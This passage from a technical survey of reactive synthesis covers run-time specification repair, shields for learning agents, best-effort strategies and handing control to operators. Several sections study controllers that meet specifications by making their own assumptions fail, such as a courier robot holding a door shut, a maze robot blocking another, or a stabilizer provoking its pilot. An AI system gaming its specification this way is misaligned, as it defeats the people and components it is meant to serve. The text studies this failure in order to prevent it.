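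In all five of their case studies, the search finds a repair that they rank above anything deletion produces. But the top-ranked repair for the mine pump is dangerous. Its new assumption is that high water and methane never coincide *while the pump is running*. It also relaxes the methane rule to let the pump run in the step after methane if high water and methane are both present in that step.

If the controller leaves the pump off when both signals appear and the methane then clears, the water rule requires the pump to be on in the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off, so the controller loses. It can avoid this only by having the pump running in the step when both signals appear, which breaks the new assumption and leaves the controller free to do anything. Every controller that meets the repaired specification must therefore run the pump in methane, in the same situation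 that prompted the repair. The specification is realizable and its formulas rank highly, but that doesn't make it safe to use.

### A shield that changes with its specification

Georgescu and colleagues built run-time repair into a shield, a component that replaces an agent's action when it would break the specification. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, and the shield allows any action that keeps the system in the winning region. When a checker detects a violation of the assumptions, the system pauses the agent, repairs the specification, synthesizes a new shield and lets the agent continue.

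The checker can catch only broken safety assumptions. For example, Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the pump to clear high water eventually. This is impossible if methane never goes away, so they had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. This is a liveness assumption, so the checker can only warn that such a period hasn't occurred for a long time.

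The agents trained in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, and were then evaluated in one where they sometimes did. The reward was always negative because it combined the cost of electricity, whose price varied, with penalties for switching the pump and for high water. An episode counted as compliant only if the methane rule and the weakened water rule both held throughout. The figures for learning agents are averages over 10 training runs with different random seeds.

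| Controller or agent | Compliant episodes after the assumption broke | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learning agent with a static shield (three versions) | 0.00 | −669 to −814 |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | −765 |

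Two of the static shields enforced only one of the original rules. The third enforced both where it could and allowed the agent's action when the rules conflicted. With this shield, the system spent 99% of its time in the winning region, but no episode was compliant because the agent ran the pump while methane was present during those conflicts. Agents trained to respect constraints by two standard methods, without any shield, complied fully in training but in only about 1% of episodes after the change.

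The adaptive shield outperformed the repaired fixed controller (−765 against −1,018) mainly because its agent can learn when pumping is cheap. The mine pump experiment didn't test whether repairing at run time is better than knowing the right specification from the start, because it didn't include a learning agent with a shield built in advance from the repaired specification.

The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step underwater. In the evaluation, it fell by two units per step once it reached 48 of the maximum 64. Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, with five seeds.

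| Shield | Episodes in which the oxygen lasted | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Static, from the original specification | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Static, from the repaired specification | 1.00 | 75.6 |
| Adaptive | 1.00 | 58.8 |

The adaptive shield kept the submarine as safe as the shield built with advance knowledge did. The difference in reward is within the noise, since the standard errors are 14 and 20. The two constrained training methods also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but they earned a reward of only about 20 because their agents learned to take hardly any risks.

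To make the specification realizable again, the repair dropped the goals of repeatedly rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The repair was easier than the description suggests, because the original specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen loss, a rule that oxygen then falls by two units per step, and an assumption that the faster loss never starts. The repair only had to delete that assumption for one oxygen level. If the designers hadn't thought of faster oxygen loss, the specification would have had no variable for it, and this kind of repair can't add one.

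### Who decides which guarantee gives way

In the mine, a repair could equally well have weakened the methane rule and kept the water rule. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show that there is no logical reason to prefer either repair, because neither set of guarantees is stronger than the other. If the variables were called *a*, *b* and *c*, nobody could tell which repair risks an explosion. They conclude that an algorithm should keep both options and let someone who knows the mine choose.

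That person usually won't be available when the violation happens, so they have to choose in advance. D'Ippolito and colleagues have engineers rank the goals beforehand. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) divides assumptions in a similar way. A repair may change those about the effects of the robot's own skills, but not those marked as "hard". Designers could mark guarantees in the same way, so that a repair could weaken the water rule but never the methane rule. If no repair within these limits works, the system should stop and call for help.

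Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel acknowledge that ranking every guarantee is harder in a large industrial specification, because the people who understand the priorities may not understand the formulas. They suggest deriving priorities from principles written in ordinary language. *INPROVF* (2025) already uses large language models to repair robot controllers after violations. A language model can use knowledge missing from the formulas, such as the fact that methane explodes, but its choice is a guess about what the mine's operators would want. The operators would still need to approve that choice, or at least limit what the model may choose.

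The most important part of repair is probably a short list of guarantees that it can never weaken. Repair only weakens a specification, so one faulty sensor reading can permanently remove a guarantee. Someone could also remove a guarantee deliberately by provoking the right violation. A stack of controllers is safer in this respect because it can restore its higher goals when conditions improve.

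### While the repair is running

The search by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications for the mine pump, which has only three variables. They consider it too slow to use at run time and suggest preparing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee. The adaptive shield pauses the agent while its simpler repair runs. This is harmless in a simulation, because the simulation can be paused too, but a real mine keeps filling with water, and the pump has to be either on or off in the meantime. A paused submarine still uses oxygen, and a courier waiting in the corridor uses one or two units per step.

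The agent may also be unable to recover by the time the violation shows. Georgescu and colleagues state that the agent's current state always lies in the repaired winning region. This doesn't follow from the conditions they prove, because a specification is realizable if the controller can win from the *starting* state. For example, suppose a courier robot assumes every step uses one unit and has driven to distance 4. Its first step back uses two, which leaves it at distance 3 with 2 units. A repair can allow two-unit steps, drop the goal of visiting distance 4 and keep the guarantee that the robot is never stranded. The new specification is realizable from the dock, but this robot can't get back there.

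In Seaquest, the violation came early enough for a repair to save the submarine. The submarine dives with 64 units of oxygen and has been under water for 16 steps when the level reaches 48. In the specification it moves 4 units of depth per step, so it is at most 64 units deep and can surface within 16 steps. At the doubled rate of oxygen use, that takes at most 32 of its 48 units. If the rate had doubled when the submarine was at depth 92 with 25 units left, surfacing would have taken 46 units, and no repair could have saved it.

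Run-time repair therefore works best together with slack. As soon as a step uses two units, a controller that makes no assumption about the battery can take over and drive the courier robot straight home, where the repair has no time limit. This is certain to work only if the robot still has at least two units for every step of the way back, so the designer has to limit its range in advance.

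## Controllers that win by breaking their own assumptions

A controller can satisfy "assumptions → guarantees" by making an assumption fail. In their survey, Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by trying hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Suppose the courier robot gets a radio link to the door's lock, so that it can secure a room at night. A new output, *hold*, keeps the door shut in the next step. The specification stays as it was:

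GF open → (G(go → open) ∧ GF a ∧ GF b).

A robot that sits in room A and sends *hold* at every step satisfies this formula. The door never opens again, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. The robot never drives at a shut door, but it also delivers nothing. The synthesis tool's output is still correct, because this controller meets the specification as written.

Synthesis tools do return controllers that win by breaking their own assumptions. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran slugs, a standard GR(1) tool, on a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. Under this assumption,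 the controlled robot can meet its goal because the second robot can't block the middle forever. But slugs produced a controller that waits until the second robot has left for the upper row, then drives the controlled robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle instead. Either way, the second robot can't keep visiting both of its corners, so the assumption fails.

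### Four aims, of which the implication covers one

Bloem and colleagues list four things that a good controller should do:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** if no controller can force the guarantees, try to meet them anyway, in case the environment doesn't do its worst.
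- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

They also rate the four possible outcomes of a run under different approaches. Only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome for the courier | Standard synthesis | Rating that discourages laziness | Rating that rewards cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door keeps opening and the robot delivers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
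| The door stays shut and the robot delivers by another route | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| The door stays shut and the robot doesn't deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The door keeps opening and the robot doesn't deliver | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Standard synthesis avoids the last outcome but treats the other three as equally good, so it achieves only the first aim. It doesn't favor controllers that deliver after the door has jammed, or controllers that leave the lock alone. It also fails the third aim, because it returns no controller when none can guarantee success in the worst case, a problem the next section covers.

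In the cooperative column, the worst outcome is the one the robot causes by holding the door. The only outcome that standard synthesis counts as a failure ranks higher, because there the people in the building can still use the door.

New ratings alone don't solve the problem if the algorithm still optimizes only for the worst case. The environment can keep the door shut anyway, so a courier with no other route faces the same worst outcome whether or not the courier holds the door shut. A remedy has to change what the controller may do or how the specification describes the environment.

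### GR(1)'s stricter reading

As described earlier, GR(1) tools require the controller to keep its safety guarantees until the environment first breaks a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues show what this achieves with a server that grants requests:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The assumptions are that requests keep coming (GF r) and that a client never repeats a request before it gets a grant. The operator W, "weak until", also allows the grant never to come, in which case the client must stay silent forever. The server must grant each request one step later. Under the plain implication, the server can refuse every request. The client then can't make a second request without breaking the second assumption, so requests stop and the first assumption fails.

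The strict reading rules this out, because the first missing grant breaks a safety guarantee before any safety assumption has failed. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, G(r → F g), the server can again refuse every grant under the strict reading, because no particular step violates this guarantee.

The courier has the same problem. The strict reading protects the rule against ramming the door, but a robot can hold the door shut without breaking that rule. That robot fails to meet GF a and GF b, which are both liveness guarantees.

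Adding deadlines doesn't prevent this. Suppose the specification assumes that the door opens at least once every ten steps and requires the robot to cross at least once every ten steps. If the robot holds the door shut, both deadlines expire in the same step. The environment moves first, so the safety assumption about the door has already failed when the robot has to act, and the robot no longer has to cross.

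A designer who foresees the trick can forbid *hold*, but then the robot can't secure the room at night. For the maze, the designer would have to foresee every cell where one robot can obstruct the other.

### Assumptions that the controller cannot break

A tool can check before synthesis whether the controller can break an assumption. In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) replace the guarantees with "false" and solve the resulting game from every state. The controller can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can't win from any state, the assumptions are compatible with the environment, and every controller that solves the original problem is *assumption-preserving*, meaning it never makes it impossible for the environment to meet the assumptions.

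D'Ippolito and colleagues give the example of a factory where a robot arm moves products between an input tray, an oven, a drill, a press and an output tray. The specification assumes that raw products of each type keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let a finished product return as a new raw one. Products therefore stop arriving if the arm stops working, so an arm that does nothing breaks the assumption and satisfies the specification. They suggest instead a conditional assumption that whenever the arm puts a product on the output tray, one eventually appears on the input tray.

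The courier fails the same check, because it can win the modified game by holding the door. A conditional assumption fixes this too:

GF(open ∨ hold).

This requires that, infinitely often, the door is open or the robot is holding it. The environment can always comply by opening the door whenever the robot isn't holding it. If the robot holds the door forever, the assumption is true and the robot has to deliver, which it can't do. A controller that never holds the door and drives whenever the door is open still wins. The new assumption fits the GR(1) pattern, so the designer can use the same solver.

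Nayak's assumptions, described earlier, pass this test by design, because one of the three conditions they must meet is that the environment can enforce them. Bloem and colleagues consider the test rather strong for hand-written assumptions. The maze fails it because either robot can always sit on a cell that the other needs, yet a good controller exists. The first robot can wait until the second has gone up, enter the middle, let the second reach its corner, and then move up itself.

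### Environmentally friendly synthesis

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions unchanged and restrict the controller. Besides satisfying the usual implication, the controller must be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after every finite run, the environment must still be able to meet all its liveness assumptions. No LTL formula can express this condition, because it depends on which continuations are possible, and a single trace contains only one continuation.

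The ordinary GR(1) algorithm doesn't distinguish waiting from obstruction. With the lock, the courier's game has two extra states, A-held and B-held, in which the robot holds the door shut. When room B is the goal, the inner loop adds A-shut and A-held in the same pass, because the robot is stuck in either state only while the door stays shut. The solver therefore doesn't favor a robot that waits for the door over one that holds it shut.

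The new algorithm adds a fourth loop. For one assumption P and one goal Q, it computes

νZ. μY. νX. μW. (Q ∩ CPre(Z)) ∪ CPre(Y) ∪ (¬P ∩ CondPre(W, X ∩ ¬P)).

CondPre(W, X ∩ ¬P) contains a state if some combination of moves leads from it into W and the controller can ensure that the next state is in W or in X ∩ ¬P. A state in which the robot is stuck now joins W only if some path leads from it to the goal. W starts with the states in room B. A-shut joins next, because the robot can drive into B if the door opens. A-held joins one round later, because the robot first has to release the door. The controller always gives priority to states from earlier rounds, so a waiting robot never starts to hold the door, and a robot that is holding it lets go.

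This works only if meeting the goals requires the assumptions to hold, as it does for a courier that can't visit both rooms while the door is shut. But a robot whose only goal is to keep visiting room A could do so with the door locked. In such cases, Majumdar and colleagues add the neglected assumptions to the controller's goals, which doesn't make the original implication harder to satisfy.

For algorithms that work on whole sets of states, the worst-case complexity remains quadratic in the number of states. In practice, the new algorithm was slower and produced larger controllers. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on bigger mazes and on versions where the second robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the first, which made blocking impossible.

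| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible | Standard GR(1) | Environmentally friendly GR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | Yes | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 3 × 20 | No | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | Yes | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |
| 63 × 2 | No | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

Wherever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked. Those controllers are small because standing still takes little memory, so the rows without blocking give a fairer comparison of size. In those rows, the sizes differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the tall maze and 3 in the wide one.

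The condition guarantees the environment very little. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the second robot may have to go back and recharge before continuing to its goal, and a non-conflicting controller may have closed that route. In the courier's case, the definition even permits a robot that holds the door shut for 999 of every 1,000 steps and drives through if it opens in the remaining one, because the door can still open infinitely often if people push it at exactly the right moments. The algorithm wouldn't produce this controller, though.

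A friendly controller may still abandon every guarantee when one assumption fails. Suppose the courier serves room B through an east door and room C through a west door. If someone bricks up the west door, the controller no longer has to visit room B either, even though the east door still works. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) found in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* that the obvious way of combining friendliness with robustness to such failures takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

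They instead compute a separate friendly controller for each subset of the assumptions, which takes singly exponential time. While the system runs, a monitor for each assumption estimates how likely that assumption is to keep being met, based on how often it has been met so far. The system picks controllers at random, with probabilities that depend on these estimates. In the long run, it almost surely settles on the best controller for the assumptions that keep being met. In their tests, this took at most a few hundred steps.

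The proof requires two conditions on the environment. First, the robot's actions must not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't obstruct them. Second, the time between openings must have an upper limit, though the robot needn't know it. These conditions exclude a door that shuts whenever the robot approaches, and people who stop using a corridor because the robot is always in it.

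### Synthesizing both sides

If the door has its own controller, an algorithm can synthesize both controllers together. In assume-guarantee synthesis, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger proposed in 2007, the two controllers must meet both specifications together, and each must also meet its own specification when paired with any other controller that meets the partner's specification. Without the second requirement, each controller might work only with the exact partner it was synthesized with.

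A robot that always holds the door fails the first requirement, because the door can't meet its specification of opening infinitely often. The second requirement can rule out useful pairs. Suppose a courier without the lock must cross at least once every ten steps. It could do this with a door that opens every fifth step, but not with every door that opens infinitely often, so assume-guarantee synthesis finds no solution. The designer would have to add the schedule to the door's specification.

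When the robot can lock the door, the same problem has a bad solution. The robot drives through whenever the door opens, and locks it for good the first time the door is late. With the door that opens every fifth step, both specifications are met. The robot locks any slower door, which makes that door fail its own specification and releases the robot from its obligation. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore only excludes robots that obstruct their intended partner, and still allows ones that obstruct a different partner.

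Rational synthesis gives the environment's components goals of their own and looks for strategies they have no reason to abandon. In the version that Bloem and colleagues describe, the algorithm proposes a strategy to every component and assumes that each will follow it if it is optimal. If "optimal" means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, no component can do better by changing only its own strategy. A component that can't succeed whatever it does also meets this condition. For example, if the robot's only goal is to keep visiting room A, it can lock the door and stay there. The people outside can't open the door by changing their own behaviour, so this counts as an equilibrium.

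Both methods need the other side's specification, and rational synthesis also needs the other side to accept the strategy it is assigned. These requirements are reasonable for software components from the same team, but not for visitors to an office, who have no specification.

### Levels of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by how much they achieve alone and how much they leave possible, given assumptions A and guarantees G. A controller keeps A possible if, at every point in every run, some continuation satisfies A. Combining such conditions gives 128 descriptions, but most are equivalent to others, leaving 14 distinct levels. Six of these include the usual requirement A → G, which says that the guarantees hold if the assumptions do.

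Their example is a computer firm with a service contract. If a customer's computer breaks, the firm must eventually deliver a new one, or the computer must work again and the customer must get free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic blockades eventually clear and that a technician who can reach the computer eventually fixes it. The contract doesn't mention that the firm can block the road itself.

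| What the firm ensures | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| A → G | Blocks the road and does nothing else |
| A → G, and G stays possible | Blocks the road but keeps sending supplies, in case the computer recovers by itself |
| A → G, and A stays possible | Leaves the road clear, sends a technician and supplies |
| G | Blocks the road but keeps sending new computers |
| G, and A stays possible | Leaves the road clear and keeps sending new computers |
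| Both A and G | Impossible, because the firm can't clear other people's blockades |

The courier that holds the door is at the lowest of these levels. One that leaves the door free and drives when it opens is at the third, the best it can do without a way to open the door. The third and fourth levels have no fixed order. If the courier could deliver by lift, but using the lift locked the door, the designer would have to decide whether reliable deliveries matter more than letting people use the door.

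The synthesis algorithm picks the highest level it can guarantee from the start, and the resulting controller moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour later allows it. The worst-case time is doubly exponential, as for ordinary LTL synthesis. Bloem and colleagues expect larger automata and longer running times in practice but report no experiments.

### Opponents and people

Sometimes the designer wants the controller to break an assumption. Suppose a security robot must raise the alarm infinitely often if an intruder keeps coming back to the door. The robot can meet this requirement by locking the intruder out for good, which makes the assumption false. An environmentally friendly controller would have to leave the intruder a way to return. The adversarial reading is right here because the assumption describes an attack that the owner wants to prevent.

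The courier's assumption describes something people want to do. If an assumption is also another component's specification, a controller that breaks it makes the whole system incorrect, even though the controller's own proof is valid.

People who share a space with a robot don't fit either model well. They rarely close a door just to block the robot, so treating them as adversaries can rule out tasks that would succeed every day. But they can accidentally step in front of it at the worst moment, so planning for the worst case is still right for avoiding collisions.

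Treating people as cooperative components also has risks. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* mentions a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's commands. It guarantees a smooth flight if the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but the pilot reacts to the added forces, so the stabilizer can satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into bad inputs. Requiring that good inputs always remain possible wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the requirement counts any input a person could conceivably give as possible, even if only a perfectly calm pilot could manage it.

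It also protects only what the designer wrote down. GF open leaves room for a door that opens once a week, which is useless to a nurse who needs to get through now. The designer can protect the nurse better with a safety guarantee such as

G(push → ¬hold),

which forbids the robot to hold the door in any step in which someone pushes it. The robot needs a sensor for this, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the nurse's patience or timing, and GR(1)'s strict reading enforces it for as long as the safety assumptions hold.

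## Acting well when success cannot be forced

Standard synthesis returns no controller for an unrealizable specification, even if the task would usually succeed. Bloem and colleagues again use their flight control system as an example. It may cope with far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once, which is possible but very unlikely. An engineer who can't find a believable assumption to add still needs a controller.

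Suppose the courier robot stands in a hall with three parcels. Two are for rooms B and C, whose doorways share a sliding panel that always blocks one of them and leaves the other open. The third parcel is for the basement, which the robot can reach at any time by a lift that never comes back up. In each step the robot sees which doorway is open and then hands a parcel through it, waits, or takes the lift. With *b*, *c* and *d* for the three deliveries, the task is

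F b ∧ F c ∧ F d.

No controller can guarantee this, because the panel may never move. The robot must then either wait in the hall forever or take the lift with a parcel still on board.

### Strategies that no other strategy beats

One alternative is to compare strategies by the environments they succeed against. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021), one strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other does. The dominance is strict if it also succeeds against at least one environment strategy that defeats the other. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy strictly dominates it. Game theorists call such a strategy admissible.

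A courier that takes the lift straight away can never complete the task, so any strategy that sometimes completes it strictly dominates taking the lift straight away. Using each doorway as soon as it opens and taking the lift last is a best-effort strategy.

So is a stubborn robot that insists on delivering to C first, even when only B's doorway is open. Suppose B's doorway is open at the start. If the robot uses it immediately, the panel jams for good. Otherwise, the panel slides across and later slides back. The stubborn robot succeeds here and the eager one fails. If the panel instead jams unless the robot uses the open doorway immediately, the eager robot succeeds and the stubborn one fails, so neither dominates the other.

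The same two panels show that this task has no *dominant* strategy, meaning one that dominates all others. Whatever a robot does in the first step, one of the panels makes that choice fail but would have let a robot that chose differently succeed. The survey by Bloem and colleagues blurs the distinction between dominant and best-effort strategies, but a best-effort strategy only has to be one that no other strategy dominates, which is much easier to achieve.

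A panel on a timer wouldn't react to the robot. For environments like that, it makes more sense to compare strategies on fixed input sequences. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) studies one such standard, which requires a strategy to succeed on every input sequence for which some sequence of outputs would have satisfied the formula. The eager robot meets this standard, but the stubborn one doesn't, because it fails if the panel moves only once, from C's doorway to B's.

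Good-enough strategies don't always exist either. The lamp that had to predict the door's next position has none. Whatever the door does, some sequence of signals would have been right, so a good-enough strategy would always have to produce that sequence, which requires knowing the door's future positions.

### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

Aminof and his co-authors sort histories (finite beginnings of a run) into three kinds. A history is winning if the robot can guarantee the goal from there, losing if no continuation achieves it, and pending otherwise. They use the known result that a strategy is best-effort exactly when it does as well as possible at every history it can reach. Such a strategy must guarantee the goal from a winning history and keep success possible from a pending one.

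To see why this is enough, suppose a strategy σ meets the condition but another strategy σ′ strictly dominates it. Then σ′ succeeds against some environment where σ fails. The history at which the two first act differently can't be winning, because σ would have succeeded, and it can't be losing, because σ′ did succeed. So it is pending, which means that σ can still succeed with help and that σ′ can't guarantee success. Since the environment can respond differently to the two moves, a single environment strategy can help the robot after σ's move and defeat it after the move of σ′. So σ′ doesn't dominate σ.

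A strategy that meets the condition always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) constructs one by starting with any strategy and checking it at each history. Where the strategy does worse than it could after that history, the construction replaces the rest of it with a strategy that does as well as possible. In a finite game, a more direct method is to play the ordinary winning strategy inside the winning region and follow a shortest path to the goal everywhere else, as if the environment were going to help.

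With an assumption E and a goal φ in LTLf, the algorithm by Aminof and his co-authors works as follows:

1. Build automata for ¬E, E → φ and E ∧ φ, and combine them into one game graph.
2. Solve the ordinary game for E → φ to get a winning region and a winning strategy.
3. Find the states from which the environment can enforce E, and rule out environment moves that could lead out of them.
4. In the remaining graph, search for paths to E ∧ φ as if both players were cooperating.
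5. Combine the two strategies, using the winning one wherever it applies.

Steps 2 to 4 take time linear in the size of the graph, so building the automata takes almost all the time in the worst case. Ordinary synthesis also has to build these automata. Best-effort synthesis is therefore complete for doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis. The best bound that earlier work implied was quadruply exponential.

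If a task is realizable, its best-effort strategies are exactly its winning strategies, so a designer loses nothing by asking for a best-effort one. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compared three ways of implementing the method, and the fastest outperformed leading tools that look only for winning strategies.

Step 3 is necessary because a best-effort strategy for the implication E → φ can be absurd. Aminof and his co-authors imagine the Star Wars droid C-3PO loading boxes at a space port. Its captors dismantle it if it stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before the loading is finished. Its goal is to stay in one piece until someone rescues it. If there are boxes at the start, a droid that loads nothing in the first step is certain to be dismantled under these rules. Yet no strategy that starts loading dominates idling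 for the implication, because an environment could break the rules by sparing the droid if it idles, but follow them and dismantle it if it loads. Idling would then satisfy the implication and loading would not, so the comparison has to leave out environments that break the rules.

Sometimes a designer has several descriptions of the environment and can't choose between them. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to that case, even if the descriptions contradict one another.

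### Counting the goals achieved

A best-effort courier gets no credit for partial success. If the panel jams, it stays in the hall forever with the basement parcel on board. Cao and colleagues instead split a task into objectives, give each a value, and look for a strategy σ that maximizes one of two totals:

- **Max-guarantee:** the total value of the objectives that σ achieves on every input sequence.
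- **Max-observation:** the total value that σ achieves on its worst input sequence, where different sequences may satisfy different objectives.

If each parcel is worth 1, the max-guarantee value for the courier is 1, because only the basement delivery is certain in advance. The robot can achieve this by taking the lift immediately. The max-observation value is 2, because one of the two doorways is always open. The robot can therefore deliver one parcel before taking the lift, although nobody knows beforehand whether it will go to B or C.

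If the objectives have the same values in both problems, the best max-observation result is at least as good as the best max-guarantee result, because any objective that a strategy always achieves also counts on its worst input sequence. Max-guarantee still makes sense if a delivery is useful only when the recipient can rely on it in advance.

Cao and colleagues also define an incremental version of max-observation, in which the agent must guarantee more when the environment's behavior makes that possible. If the panel moves while the robot is still in the hall, the robot must deliver the second parcel before leaving. But the robot doesn't have to wait and see whether the panel moves, because waiting isn't guaranteed to help.

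They tested these methods on 1,145 unrealizable LTLf specifications from SYNTCOMP, each with 2 to 50 parts that they treated as separate objectives. With five minutes per problem on a laptop, max-guarantee solved 1,060, basic max-observation solved 1,005, and two algorithms for the incremental version solved 1,006 and 1,008. Max-observation is slower on some problems because it always needs the whole game graph and its targets can be complicated. For example, "any 16 of these 20 objectives" covers 4,845 combinations.

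Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 problems. But each benchmark was originally a single specification, so the test may understate the benefit of max-observation for a robot with separate errands.

Adding up values is risky if some objectives are safety rules. A robot that treats "never drive at a shut door" as one objective among several may break that rule to deliver two more parcels. Cao and colleagues let the designer choose objectives that the strategy must guarantee while it maximizes the value of the rest, and safety rules should be among the guaranteed ones.

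### Exploiting an opponent's mistakes

A strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent may fail to exploit the mistakes of an imperfect one. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann study this problem for infinite games in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, using a version of LTL with five truth values. For "always p", the five values correspond to p holding at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never.

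In one example, the most the controller can force is for p to hold infinitely often. If the opponent makes a mistake, the controller can do better by moving to a state where p holds forever. An ordinary winning strategy may go back to the start, because it was designed only for positions that perfect play reaches. An *adaptive* strategy monitors the run for such mistakes and always aims for the best value it can still enforce.

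A *strongly adaptive* strategy also gives the opponent as many chances as possible to make mistakes. Nayak and colleagues show that such a strategy doesn't always exist. The courier has a similar problem after its first delivery. Each extra step in the hall gives the panel another chance to move, but if the courier stays forever, it never makes the basement delivery, so there is no best time to leave. Computing either kind of strategy, or finding that no strongly adaptive one exists, takes doubly exponential time, as for ordinary LTL synthesis.

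### Calling a person in time

The controller can also hand over to a human operator. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) sets four requirements for such a controller. It must decide whether to call the operator based on what it has already observed, call only when necessary, call at least T steps before a possible failure (where T is the operator's response time), and work correctly until the operator takes over.

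In one example, a car must keep another car in sight. A third car can cut in and, within two time steps, block the first car's view and path. While driving, the first car's controller checks whether the other cars are following a counterstrategy computed in advance, which avoids false alarms when the traffic is harmless.

The courier's counterstrategy is a panel that stays where it is. Every panel looks like this at first, so the check is useful only if the task has a deadline. If the robot has 60 steps and a caretaker needs 10 to arrive and free the panel, the robot should call shortly before step 50. Calling much earlier disturbs the caretaker on days when the panel would have moved by itself.

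In Li and colleagues' model, the operator has the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller, so an operator with only these can't force success from a lost position either. Handing over control helps if the operator can see further than the sensors or can act outside the model, such as by pushing the panel by hand. Whether it helps also depends on the response time, because the controller guarantees nothing beyond that time.

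### Replacing the opponent with probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the adversary with an environment that moves at random with known probabilities, and the algorithm looks for the strategy with the highest chance of success or the highest expected reward. If the panel moves with probability 1/100 in each step, a courier robot that waits as long as necessary delivers all three parcels with probability 1, after waiting about 100 steps on average. But if the panel has jammed, the robot waits forever.

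Bloem and colleagues warn that a strategy that is optimal against random moves may lose to an adversary, even in a game the controller could have won. They suggest using probabilities to choose between winning moves, or to decide what to do in positions that are already lost.

A stochastic game combines chance with an adversary, so the designer needs to know only a lower limit on the panel's chance of moving. Suppose this chance can change from step to step, perhaps in response to the robot, but never falls below 1/100. The adversary then picks any probability of at least 1/100 at each step. The probability that the panel stays still for n steps is at most 0.99ⁿ, so waiting still succeeds with probability 1. This guarantee fails if the real chance can drop to zero.

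Another approach is to require a worst-case guarantee and then maximize the expected value among the strategies that provide it. Bloem and colleagues mention work by Bruyère and others that combines the two kinds of reasoning. The courier can do this by delivering one parcel, waiting for a limited time and then taking the lift, which guarantees that it delivers at least two parcels. If the panel moves with probability 1/100 per step, a limit of 100 steps raises the expected number of deliveries to 2.63, and a limit of 300 steps raises it to 2.95. If the estimate of that probability is wrong, the courier wastes at most 300 steps. This approach is probably the most sensible choice for a task like this one.

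### The worst case over a set of environments

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. The post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) argues that no agent acting in the real world can do so, because the world is more complex than the agent. A hypothesis is therefore a set of possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to its members. The agent scores each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by its lowest expected reward across the environments in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score.

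If the courier's set includes a panel that never moves, and each parcel is worth 1, the best score is 2. If only the complete task counts, every policy scores zero, so the rule does not distinguish between them and is no more helpful than a result of "unrealizable".

An agent can also score each policy under several hypotheses and weight the scores by ordinary probabilities. A hypothesis under which every policy scores the same then has no effect on the choice. Suppose a courier gives some weight to "the panel may never move" and some to "it moves with probability at least 1/100 per step". If only completing the whole task counts, the courier will therefore wait.

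Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show how an agent can learn which hypotheses hold. They give the example of a household robot for which fixed probabilities describe objects fairly well, while only a set of probability distributions can describe people. For each action a, a model M gives a set M(a) of distributions over outcomes, and the environment may choose any of them in each round, depending on what has happened so far. For a reward r, the best average that the agent can guarantee under M is

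maxₐ min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r].

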